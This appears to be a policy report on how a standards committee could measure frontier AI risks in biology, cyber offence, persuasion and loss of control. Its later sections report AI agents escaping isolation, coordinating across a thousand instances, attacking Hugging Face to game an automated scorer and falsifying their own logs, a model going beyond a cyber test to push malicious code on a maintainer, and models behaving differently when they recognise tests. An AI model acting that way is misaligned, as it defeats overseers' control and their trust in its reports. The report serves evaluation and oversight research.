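Once a model is capable enough to worry about, the remaining risk depends on its safeguards, and developers have no agreed way to show that these work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) offers companies a shared classification of safeguards against biological misuse but does not measure how well they work. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6 percent of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive biological information despite the models' safeguards.

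In June 2026, GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* proposed that companies test their safeguards on shared benchmarks. They would report how easily people can get round the safeguards, how the model performs when someone does, and how often it refuses harmless questions. They would report these results separately for each way they offer the model, because the same model may have strict filters in a public chatbot and looser ones for approved scientists. *BioTIER* (2026) may be a suitable benchmark. It tests whether a model declines dangerous biological requests, including disguised ones, while still answering harmless questions.

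Besides refusals, safeguards include account checks and monitoring after release, which GovAI notes that current evaluations mostly neglect. GovAI only sketches how evaluators could combine all of these into "safeguard levels" for different kinds of attacker. A committee could adopt the reporting rules now, but defining the levels would have to wait for further work.

Righetti co-wrote STREAM, the Active Site paper and GovAI's June proposal. This should make the three easier to combine, but it also means much of the emerging common practice depends on a small group of people.

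### The missing pass mark

A pass mark based on question benchmarks would already have caused problems. A 2024 standard that required developers to withhold any model that beat virologists on a written test would have blocked o3 in 2025. Shortly afterwards, Active Site found that models of that generation gave novices little measurable help with a whole laboratory workflow.

A pass mark based on trials would have the opposite problem, because the results arrive late. Active Site's participants finished in August 2025, and the paper appeared in February 2026. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. Righetti suggests running trials about twice a year and using them to check the benchmarks that companies run on every model. He argues that the Active Site trial's $1.9 million cost is manageable, but the trial also took four people more than a year of dedicated work, and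 such people are scarce. His plan assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards if a later trial finds a problem, which it cannot do for a model that people have already downloaded.

Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI also have thresholds that concern skilled people, such as trained biologists designing new weapons. Righetti expects trials with experts to be substantially harder than trials with novices, because experts are harder to recruit and success in original research is harder to define. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* gathers evidence that AI can already help at several separate stages, from design to automated laboratory work, but none of it shows AI taking someone through the whole process. Anyone setting a limit would have to estimate how the stages combine.

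The committee would then have to estimate how much harm a given uplift would cause. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* reports that forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. On that estimate, a committee that set the limit at fivefold would be accepting a doubled risk, which is more a political decision than a technical one. The estimate is also shaky, because forecasters had expected 27 percent of Active Site's language-model group to complete the workflow, about five times the real figure.

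A committee could still specify what a company must do when nobody can rule out the danger. GovAI's October report recommends linking each capability threshold to a named response, and Righetti wants companies to have safeguards ready before a trial shows that they are needed. A standard could therefore require strong biological safeguards on any model that matches experts on agreed benchmarks, until trials give good reason to relax them. That rule would have applied to the models of mid-2025, which helped novices in the laboratory only modestly at most. Much of the burden would have fallen on biologists whose legitimate questions the filters refused to answer.

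## Measuring cyber risk

Cyber offence is the easiest of the Code's four compulsory risks to test. Unlike the laboratory work in the Active Site trial, hacking happens entirely on computers, so a model can attempt the whole task, often against copies of real software. A program can then check whether it succeeded. Testers can also time human experts on the same tasks, which gives them a scale of difficulty that outsiders understand.

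### How the tests work

Capture-the-flag exercises come from hacking competitions. The tester hides a string of characters, the flag, in a small computer system, and the model has to exploit a weakness to reach it. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that has tested frontier models since 2023, has 96 such tasks. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* divides them into four levels of difficulty. The easiest suit people with a technical background but little security knowledge, and the hardest require experts with at least ten years' experience.

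Vulnerability tasks use flaws in real programs. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes the main sets. CyberGym contains 1,507 flaws that people have already found and fixed. The model gets a description of a flaw and must make the faulty program crash. The crash counts only if the fixed program does not crash on the same input, because otherwise the model may have hit a different flaw. ExploitBench covers 41 flaws in part of the Chrome browser and measures how far a model gets from a crash towards full control. An attacker must be able to both find and exploit flaws, which are separate skills.

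A network range is a simulated network that the model has to take over step by step. UK AISI's main range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and 32 steps, and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network. Testers record how many steps it completes on average and how many attempts reach the end. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system.

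People still have to review the automatic results, because every model examined in UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* sometimes tried forbidden shortcuts.

### From success rates to task lengths

UK AISI defines the length of a capture-the-flag task as the time an expert would need to complete it. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It then fits a curve to a model's success rate at different lengths to find the length at which the model succeeds 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, that length was 16 minutes.

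UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in February 2026 the institute estimated this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a separate study by Lyptus Research, which tested ten professional security experts and found a doubling every 5.7 months since 2024. The two teams used different success rates and different experts but found roughly the same pace, which is a good sign for repeatability.

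The length itself is much less stable, because it depends on how much computing the testers allow. They measure this in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. In UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task let the best models handle tasks that take people about 2 hours, and 50 million tokens raised this to about 14 hours. The larger budget also made the past year's trend about 60 percent steeper. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a small budget cuts off the longest tasks first.

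In cyber tests, part of the elicitation effort that the Code requires can be measured in dollars. A 100-million-token attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. UK AISI keeps the 2.5-million-token budget so that it can compare models over time, but a criminal could easily afford forty times as many tokens.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted the model to vetted partners, who would use it to secure software under the Project Glasswing programme. The model could find unknown flaws in real software with little human help, and in many cases it could write working attacks that exploited them. Anthropic explained in the model's system card, its published safety report, that it had started testing the model on real software because scores on nearly all its benchmarks were too close to the maximum to show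 further improvement.

UK AISI tested the model separately and reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that it solved 73 percent of the expert-level tasks, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. It was the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. Within weeks the institute received a newer version of the model, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

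Some people thought that Anthropic had exaggerated, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several benchmarks. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index, on which Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 percent interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch AI explained that some of the earlier comparisons had used a weaker version of Mythos Preview, and others had used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum.

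The index mostly measures exploitation. Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code, so it turned to public records. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. The increase may reflect spending as well as a better model, because Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with as much spending. Only the case of curl, a heavily audited code library whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners, partly separates the two explanations. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw there and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear, and probably came more from fewer false alarms and better identification of which flaws matter.

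Results published in September fit this split between finding flaws and exploiting them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a test in which models search open-source programs for flaws without hints. Mythos 5.1 found a flaw in 78.7 percent of trials, and two earlier models did so in 80.0 and 79.4 percent. But Mythos 5.1 produced the most serious kind of exploit 17 times, compared with 13 and 4 times for the earlier models. The similar scores for finding flaws could also mean that the models have reached the test's ceiling, since Epoch AI notes that defects in a benchmark can put its real maximum well below 100 percent.

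Anthropic kept models of this class from the public for two months. SC Media reported that about 200 organisations had access before June, when *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) announced a public version, Fable. Fable's safeguards pass risky requests to a weaker model, while approved users get Mythos, the same model with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic used the same arrangement for version 5.2 in November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that the new Fable blocked 55 percent fewer requests in early tests, though Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as before. As with biological risk, an assessor therefore needs separate results for the underlying model and the public version.

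### How quickly the tests wear out

At a doubling every 4.7 months, the tasks in a test would have to become about six times longer each year just to stay equally hard. Results from Anthropic and the government institutes show how far the tests have fallen behind:

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 40 capture-the-flag challenges | US government testers used it to assess OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 | Mythos Preview solved all 35 that Anthropic ran, every time, in April 2026 |
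| CyberGym | Claude Opus 4.6: 67% | Mythos Preview: 83% in April 2026; Anthropic had dropped the test by September |
| Exploiting known flaws in the Firefox browser | Claude Opus 4.6: two successes in several hundred attempts, before Anthropic made the exercise a formal test | Mythos 5.1: 245 successes in 250 attempts in September 2026 |
| UK AISI's six capture-the-flag tasks of eight hours or more | No model could complete any expert-level task before April 2025 | Mythos Preview solved all six every time by May 2026 |

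The Firefox test became nearly useless within about five months of its introduction. It also covered less than its 250 trials suggest. Anthropic found that almost all of Mythos Preview's successful attempts relied on the same two flaws, both of which Mozilla had since repaired.

UK AISI's longest task takes an expert about 12 hours, less than the 14 hours that the best models managed on the larger budget. The institute is writing harder tests, but these take time to build, and few experts can spare a day or more to be timed on the longest tasks.

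### From a score to real attacks

A high score shows that a model can attack a certain kind of target under certain conditions. UK AISI's cyber ranges have no defenders watching the network and no penalty for setting off an alarm, and their builders deliberately left a way through. The institute therefore said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

The same test score can correspond to different levels of risk, because defenders can use the model too. Suppose a company takes 30 days to patch a flaw after it becomes public, and attackers need 40 days to write an attack that uses it, so the company is safe. If a model cuts the attackers' time to 3 days, the company is exposed for 27 days. If the company also uses the model to test and install its patches within 5 days, it is exposed for only 2.

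Defenders do get results this way. UK AISI's engineers spent two weeks using frontier models to look for problems in a copy of their research platform. UK AISI reported that they found and fixed several real ones, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Defenders who can use the strongest closed models also get a head start, because open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, lag behind them. UK AISI estimated this lag at 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. But many organisations won't use this time, and once a model's parameters are public, its developer can no longer monitor its use or withdraw it.

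Nobody seems to have measured how far the models of 2026 have changed the number or cost of successful attacks. The most detailed attempt to quantify the change in real attacks is still the 2025 study of nine kinds of cyberattack, whose tentative estimates date from before Mythos Preview. foxphilip's blog post *5 Takes on Mythos* reports opinions ranging from hundreds of billions in possible damage to the view that small open models can do much the same as Mythos. Epoch AI used real-world public records, but these count flaws that someone found and reported, which mostly helps defenders.

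Without such a figure, Anthropic's compliance framework describes its two tiers for cyber offence in words. A model in the first tier gives meaningful help with known techniques but depends on people to complete large operations. A model in the second tier runs whole operations alone and develops new methods of attack. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in the first tier, despite its 98 percent on the Firefox test, because the company had not seen it develop new methods. That placement may well be right, but an outsider could not work it out from the scores.

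### A pass mark and the next release

Suppose that in February 2026 a committee had chosen The Last Ones as its test and required developers to restrict access to any model that completed more than 24 of its 32 steps on average. That limit is halfway between complete success and the average of 16 steps completed by Claude Opus 4.6, the best model at the time. The later results come from UK AISI and from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

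| Model | Tested | Average steps | Attempts that reached the end | Result under the 24-step limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | By April | 16 | None | No restriction |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 22 | 3 of 10 | No restriction |
| Kimi K3 | July | 17 | 1 of 10 | No restriction |
| Most capable US models | July | 28.5 | Up to 7 of 10 | Restricted |

The limit fails for the next major model, Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from the public. The model stays below the limit even though it completed three of its ten attempts, and an attacker who can pay for ten attempts needs only one to work. Those three account for 96 of the 220 steps the model completed, so the other seven averaged about 18, hardly better than Opus 4.6.

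The committee might then change the rule to cover any model that finishes even once. By July, that would include four closed models already publicly released with safeguards. It would also include Kimi K3, whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks during the tests, and which its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, planned to let anyone download. The rule would treat all five alike, although they pose quite different risks. The leading models would also be so close to the maximum score that the range could hardly measure further improvement.

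Hidden flags, repaired flaws in real software, simulated networks and human completion times have all remained useful for measuring cyber risk, although testers keep having to replace the individual tasks. A committee could therefore already specify how to run and report a cyber test. Developers would test the strongest version of the model with its safeguards off, raising the token budget until the score stops improving. They would report complete attempts as well as averages, and repeat the test when the model changes, since UK AISI's results for Mythos Preview changed within weeks. They would also have to isolate the test properly, because OpenAI's agents broke into another company during a cyber evaluation in July 2026.

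The tasks would go in a separate list that a faster body could update, just as public catalogues of software flaws grow without anyone rewriting the standards that refer to them. The committee could still decide when a task set must be removed, for example once a leading model solves 90 percent of it. UK AISI's planned ranges will include active monitoring and a response to intrusions, so a model that completes 16 steps on one of them may be more dangerous than one that completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones.

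## Measuring manipulation and loss of control

The Code requires signatories to assess the risks of manipulation and loss of control, though a program cannot check for either in the way it can check whether a model has broken into a computer. Researchers studying manipulation can measure how far a conversation changes someone's mind, but they have not agreed how much change, or what kind, counts as harm. Loss of control is a clearer harm, since people would no longer be able to direct or stop the model, but tests that predict what a model will do when nobody is testing it are hard to find.

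### Persuasion and manipulation

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion from manipulation by method. Persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, while manipulation deceives them. A doctor who talks a patient into giving up smoking, for example, has changed the patient's behaviour without manipulating anyone. The Code needs a distinction like this because the risk it describes is that a model helps someone distort beliefs or behaviour.

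Most experiments measure only changes in opinion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text, typically for about 14 minutes, with a model or a person who tried to change their view, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted about a non-political topic.

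The models were more persuasive than every group of people. They moved opinions 8.2 points further than members of the public did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. They also beat 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for them. After eight hours of coaching, which included practice against the AI, the debaters were still 4.1 points behind. In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. A conversation with a model raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for a conversation with a canvasser.

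The models' advantage seems to come from how much they write. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held a model to human length and speed, it only matched the coached debaters. The same model could therefore pass or fail a "better than experts" threshold depending on whether the test limits the length and speed of its replies, much as the result of a cyber test depends on the token budget.

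Hackenburg and colleagues also counted the factual claims in the conversations. Opinions moved more when the persuader made more claims, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants who heard more false claims were barely more likely to think their partner had made things up. A test that records only the change in opinion could therefore give the same score to a model that makes true claims and one that invents statistics. Asking participants whether they felt deceived would not distinguish the two models either, so a tester would have to check whether the claims were true.

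### One conversation or eight weeks

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied conditions closer to ordinary use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. Over eight weeks, the first group used a chatbot that quietly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second group used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

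The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force users into an openly persuasive conversation.

The two studies use "points" to mean different things. Hackenburg and colleagues report average movement on a scale from 0 to 100, while Velez and colleagues convert their results into the share of people who would change their answer. Someone who moves from 45 to 55 has moved ten points on the scale but may have switched sides on the yes-or-no question. A committee that set a limit of "five points" would have to say which kind it meant.

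Even with the unit settled, the experiments support different thresholds:

| Possible threshold | Evidence | Where the tested models stand |
|---|---|---|
| More persuasive than ordinary campaign advertising | Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models with 19,145 participants | Above |
| More persuasive than skilled people in a text conversation | Hackenburg and colleagues | Above at full speed, level at human speed |
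| Moves its users' opinions by five points without their noticing | Velez and colleagues | Below |
| Distorts the judgement of an important decision-maker | None of these three studies | Unknown |

The first two thresholds describe what a model can do when someone is willing to listen, and a committee that adopted either would restrict leading models already on sale. The third describes what happened in one kind of covert use, and adopting it would probably not restrict any models yet.

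Neither result is enough to estimate how much harm a campaign could do, because that also depends on how many people it reaches. If a campaign persuaded 5 percent of voters to have one open conversation with a model, and each conversation had the effect that Velez and colleagues measured, opinion among all voters would move by about 1 point (5 percent of 21). A covert operator would not need willing listeners, but would have to control a chatbot that every voter used for eight weeks to get the same result. A 1-point shift would decide a very close referendum but would not change the outcome of most others.

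The effect also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A threshold based on opinions measured straight after a conversation would suit a campaign in the last week before a vote but exaggerate the danger of one that ended a year before the vote.

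Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that these results have no visible counterpart outside experiments, although campaigns and intelligence agencies could use the same models. That is a fair reason to distrust a pass mark based on short conversations with paid participants, but weaker evidence that the risk is small, because a successful covert campaign would be hard to see. In *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), UK AISI cites reports of extremist groups using AI to recruit more people, and of others using it to produce material for influence operations, but says these examples do not show how well the methods work.

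### Why some frameworks leave manipulation out

Companies have drawn different conclusions from this uncertainty. The Future of Life Institute compared the safety frameworks in force in late 2025. Anthropic had considered persuasion and left it out, explaining that the capability was "not yet sufficiently understood to include in the current commitments". OpenAI and Meta did not list it among their main risks. Google DeepMind included harmful manipulation and gave it a separate capability threshold.

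Companies have since revised some of these frameworks, and Anthropic and OpenAI now have to assess manipulation because they have signed the Code. Anthropic's reason for leaving it out still matters to a standards committee. If a leading developer thought in 2025 that the capability was too poorly understood for a voluntary promise, it would have been odd to set a legally effective limit on it soon afterwards.

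The forecasts that the Code's Signatory Taskforce discussed in March 2026 have the same problem. A company's forecast of when its models will reach the next risk tier for manipulation means little until the company has chosen what the tier measures. Two companies with equally persuasive models could report different results, with one saying it had already passed the tier and the other saying it was years away.

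A committee could still standardise how companies run and report a persuasion test. It could require a control conversation, a stated message length and speed, a check on the accuracy of the model's claims, and a second measurement some months later. The second measurement would usually come after the model's release, so companies would have to publish an early figure and correct it.

### Ability, tendency and opportunity

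Manipulation can also be a route to loss of control. UK AISI reports that in the summer of 2026 a model went beyond its instructions during a cyber test and tried to persuade the human maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Nobody had asked the model to deceive anyone, and tests of persuasion do not address what a model will do on its own.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* treats loss of control rather as a detective treats a crime, looking for means, motive and opportunity. Ability, tendency and opportunity are plainer names for the same three parts, and each needs a different kind of evidence:

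| Part | Question | What assessors do | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Could the model do serious harm without permission? | Set tasks that a runaway agent would have to complete, such as breaking into a computer | What many agents could do together |
| Tendency | Would it try? | Create situations where breaking a rule would help, and count how often the model breaks it | Rare behaviour, and behaviour that appears only outside tests |
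| Opportunity | Would it succeed despite the safeguards? | Examine how the company monitors its agents and limits their access | Weaknesses that neither the company nor the assessor thought of |

Serious harm requires all three, so a company can base its argument for safety on whichever is easiest to rule out. When models were weak, it was enough to show that they lacked the ability, but this no longer works because leading models now complete most of the available cyber tests.

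Tendency is much harder to rule out, partly because of scale. If a model never breaks the rules in 300 test runs, a standard calculation shows that its true rate of rule-breaking could still be as high as 1 percent. If the company runs 50,000 agents, up to 500 could break the rules. A test large enough to exclude that would be expensive, and it would be informative only if the test situations resembled real ones.

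For its report, METR obtained access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including the models' written reasoning, and to private information about how the companies monitor them. It assessed whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents of early 2026 plausibly could start small ones but not make them very hard to find or shut down. It expected that to change substantially within months.

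### When a model recognises the test

A driving test shows only how people drive while an examiner is watching, though it is still useful because a learner who passes has shown some skill. But a test of a model's tendencies is meant to predict how the model behaves when nobody is watching. If the model can tell a test from real use and acts differently in the two, the result shows only how it behaves when tested.

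Models can often tell when they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) measures how well they distinguish records of tests from records of real use, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Four open models scored about 0.8, and the leading closed models also did well above chance. Anthropic looks for this awareness directly, using tools that read a model's internal states during safety tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company found that treating the situation as a test had influenced a choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43 percent of the test records. For three earlier models, the figures were 32 to 36 percent. The post objects that Anthropic did not say whether the influence made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

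A tester who knew the direction and size of the effect could correct for it, but the evidence points both ways:

- *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which models misbehaved more once researchers had removed their awareness of being tested. Tests would then make models look too safe.
- At OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for did make a large difference, and a false description moved the results in the opposite direction from a true one.
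- In a small experiment, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 percent, while that of the previous version barely changed, from 57 to 53 percent. The author calls the result very tentative.

The last result makes it hard to write a fixed method, because a correction worked out for one model version may be wrong for the next. If a standard had required testers to announce the test, the newer model would have looked nearly five times as honest as it did without the announcement, but the announcement would have made hardly any difference to the previous model.

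*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge whether one frontier model was misaligned, meaning disposed to act against its developers' intentions. The model had mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable. A standard would need to allow for an inconclusive evaluation and state what the company must do next. Otherwise a company could truthfully report that no outside evaluator had found a problem, even though the evaluator had reached no conclusion.

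### Comparing two copies of a model

Some researchers are trying to measure models' tendencies in a way that depends less on disguising the test. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. Much of a modern model's training consists of attempting tasks that an automatic grader scores. The developer hopes the model will learn to do what people want, but it may learn to do whatever the grader rewards. Ordinary tests cannot distinguish these two outcomes as long as the grader rewards good behaviour.

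Højmark and colleagues tested how far a model follows what it believes its grader wants. They wrote one set of false documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. A second set stated the reverse. They trained one copy of a model on each set, so that the copies differed mainly in what they had learned about the grader. Then they gave both copies a task that the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The more the copies' behaviour differed, the more the model was following the grader's supposed wishes.

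They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its training, before any safety training:

| Version | Broke the promise when the documents said the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when they said the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version could look very honest or very dishonest depending on what it had learned about the grader. A developer who ran only an ordinary honesty test with a grader known to reward honesty might have seen a figure near the 9 percent. The researchers also tested the method on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to cheat. The difference rose from 33 points in the original model to 86 in the trained one, so the method does detect a tendency that was deliberately trained in.

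Højmark and colleagues trained the false information into the model instead of stating it in the instructions, because a capable model may recognise a stated preference as a test. In one of their examples, a model took a stated grader preference for a trap and sided with OpenAI's leaders instead. Only the difference between the copies' percentages is informative. The individual percentages are not natural rates of dishonesty, because the training documents can themselves change how honest the model is. In the earlier version, both sets of documents made the model more honest than it had been before, probably because they mentioned honesty so much.

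The method also requires retraining the model, which companies rarely let outsiders do. Højmark and colleagues say that reward-seeking can vary between kinds of task. A committee could describe the procedure in a technical specification so that other teams could repeat it, but it could not yet say how large a difference should stop a release.

### The July 2026 incident

The most informative evidence about tendency in 2026 came from an accident. In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a cyber benchmark that asks agents to attack a program through one particular flaw. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Many found a way to communicate, and some then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI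 studying the records.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Around 95 percent of the agents came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and most of the rest from GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

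The benchmark gave the agents a reason to cheat. Its designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs cannot be attacked in the required way. Agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Their written reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was outside their task. They had already worked out how to produce the correct answers, but assumed that a second check would catch them. OpenAI had not installed such a check, so the attack would not have improved their scores.

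The incident had two advantages over any planned test. Nobody had set up the situation to tempt the agents, and there were enough of them for unusual behaviour to appear. The incident showed several weaknesses in earlier assessments.

The first concerns cooperation. Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that she had expected to find a few agents that had broken out separately. The best-known earlier cases of cheating involved single agents altering a test or reading an answer file. In July, agents instead divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. METR thinks the group did things that one agent of similar ability probably could not have done, even with much more time. Testing one agent at a time would underestimate both what such a group can do and what it will try.

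The incident also means that assessors can no longer assume that a log shows what an agent did. In July 2026, about 7 percent of the agents whose records METR studied had falsified some entry about their actions. The cases METR found were small trials and easy to spot, and the agents seemed to leave their written reasoning alone, so reading it still worked as a check. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how AI review of GPT-5's written reasoning had helped METR judge that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose.

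METR's early 2026 judgement that agents could plausibly act without permission on a small scale, and that the danger would soon grow, has held up fairly well. The July agents do not quite fit its definition of a rogue deployment, because OpenAI launched them itself, though it had not authorised what they did. METR attached no probability to its judgement, so nobody can say precisely how accurate it was. Cotra now thinks, speaking for herself, that agents will probably be able to keep a hidden deployment running inside an AI company within about six months. She bases this forecast on one incident and her view of how fast abilities are growing.

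The investigation was limited by the dates OpenAI chose, which left out unauthorised message boards during training since May and a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The records were so long that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although agents running that model had taken part in the attack. They caught it making mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI could also remove private information from the report, though METR says that any omission important to its conclusions is marked with a note.

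### Safety cases and incident records

If tests of tendency are this unreliable, regulators could put more weight on safety cases, which are developers' own arguments that their models are safe, and on records of what models have done. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically, and independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones or at least review the investigations. METR had already collected dozens of incidents from the major AI companies.

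A developer could argue that its agents have no opportunity to cooperate without staff noticing because it keeps them apart. OpenAI might have argued this on 7 July. It had discovered days earlier that agents were misusing an internal system, paused some of its tests, repaired the weakness and started again with a clean copy of the system. Agents were exchanging messages again by the next day. A safety case written on 7 July could have cited the repair in good faith and been wrong. But it would have stated the assumption that the agents were isolated, so an outside reviewer could have asked for proof.

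There is not yet agreement on what a safety case must contain. For loss of control, reviewers could also disagree about how to weigh the evidence. One might accept that a model has never been caught cheating as evidence that it does not cheat, while another might reject this because the model could have recognised the tests. Reviewers would also need to decide whether strong evidence about monitoring can make up for having almost none about the model's tendencies. Until they agree, a requirement to write a safety case could produce long documents that assessors judge inconsistently.

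Incident records have a similar problem, because they depend on what companies look for and disclose. A company that monitors its agents closely will find more incidents, and so look more dangerous, than one that does not. METR let any of the four companies in its study withdraw silently before publication, and admits that its need for good relations affected some of its decisions. Campaigners whose open letter Uuk summarises want the EU to be able to check companies' claims itself.

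METR's experience is also a reason to start writing some of this down. It had to negotiate its study with four companies without an established template, and it wants clearer standards for what companies must show assessors and the public. A committee could define "incident" to cover training and internal testing as well as released products. It could also require companies to keep agents' logs where the agents cannot alter them, and to report how many runs they monitored and how many went wrong. METR's report on July says only that there were at least tens of thousands of runs, so outsiders cannot calculate what share of the agents took part.

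## What governments and developers have already written down

A consensus standard has to be based on some existing agreement. The EU has the Code, and governments, companies and research institutes elsewhere have been writing guidance on frontier risks since 2023. A European committee could use whatever they agree on. How much it could use depends on how specific these documents are and whether their writers reached the same conclusions independently.

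### The UK's list of 2023

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) was the first government overview, published five days before the first international summit on AI safety. It lists nine processes, including testing models, protecting them from theft, labelling AI-generated material and checking training data. The government called the list a menu and stressed that it was not policy, so companies could choose which processes to adopt.

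Most companies have since done less than its passage on thresholds recommends. The government said a company should describe specific observations in advance, so that several people with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed a threshold, and should set a lower "buffer" threshold that triggers action early. But it conceded that the science of evaluation was too young for such observations to catch every risk reliably, and suggested that companies also use forecasts and exploratory tests.

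UK AISI has since written narrower, more technical guidance. Under its 2025 principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse, a developer states what its safeguards must achieve, collects evidence that they work, plans further checks after release and argues that all this is sufficient. The developer decides what counts as sufficient. UK AISI has also published a protocol for elicitation experiments. Both documents are voluntary.

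### American drafts and a classified threshold

The nearest American equivalent of the Code's safety chapter is NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), known as AI 800-1. NIST is the US government's measurement and standards agency, and "dual-use" models are those that can do serious harm as well as good. The guidelines are voluntary and cover deliberate misuse, so they leave out most of what the Code calls loss of control. They recommend that developers work out how people could misuse a model, plan for it, measure the risk before release and keep monitoring afterwards, but they let developers set their own limits.

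NIST's US AI Safety Institute wrote the first draft in July 2024. NIST says that more than 70 experts commented on it and that the second draft, of January 2025, added an appendix on evaluation methods. The agency took comments on the second draft until 15 March 2025. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024), the web page for this work, lists only the second draft, and no final version seems to have followed.

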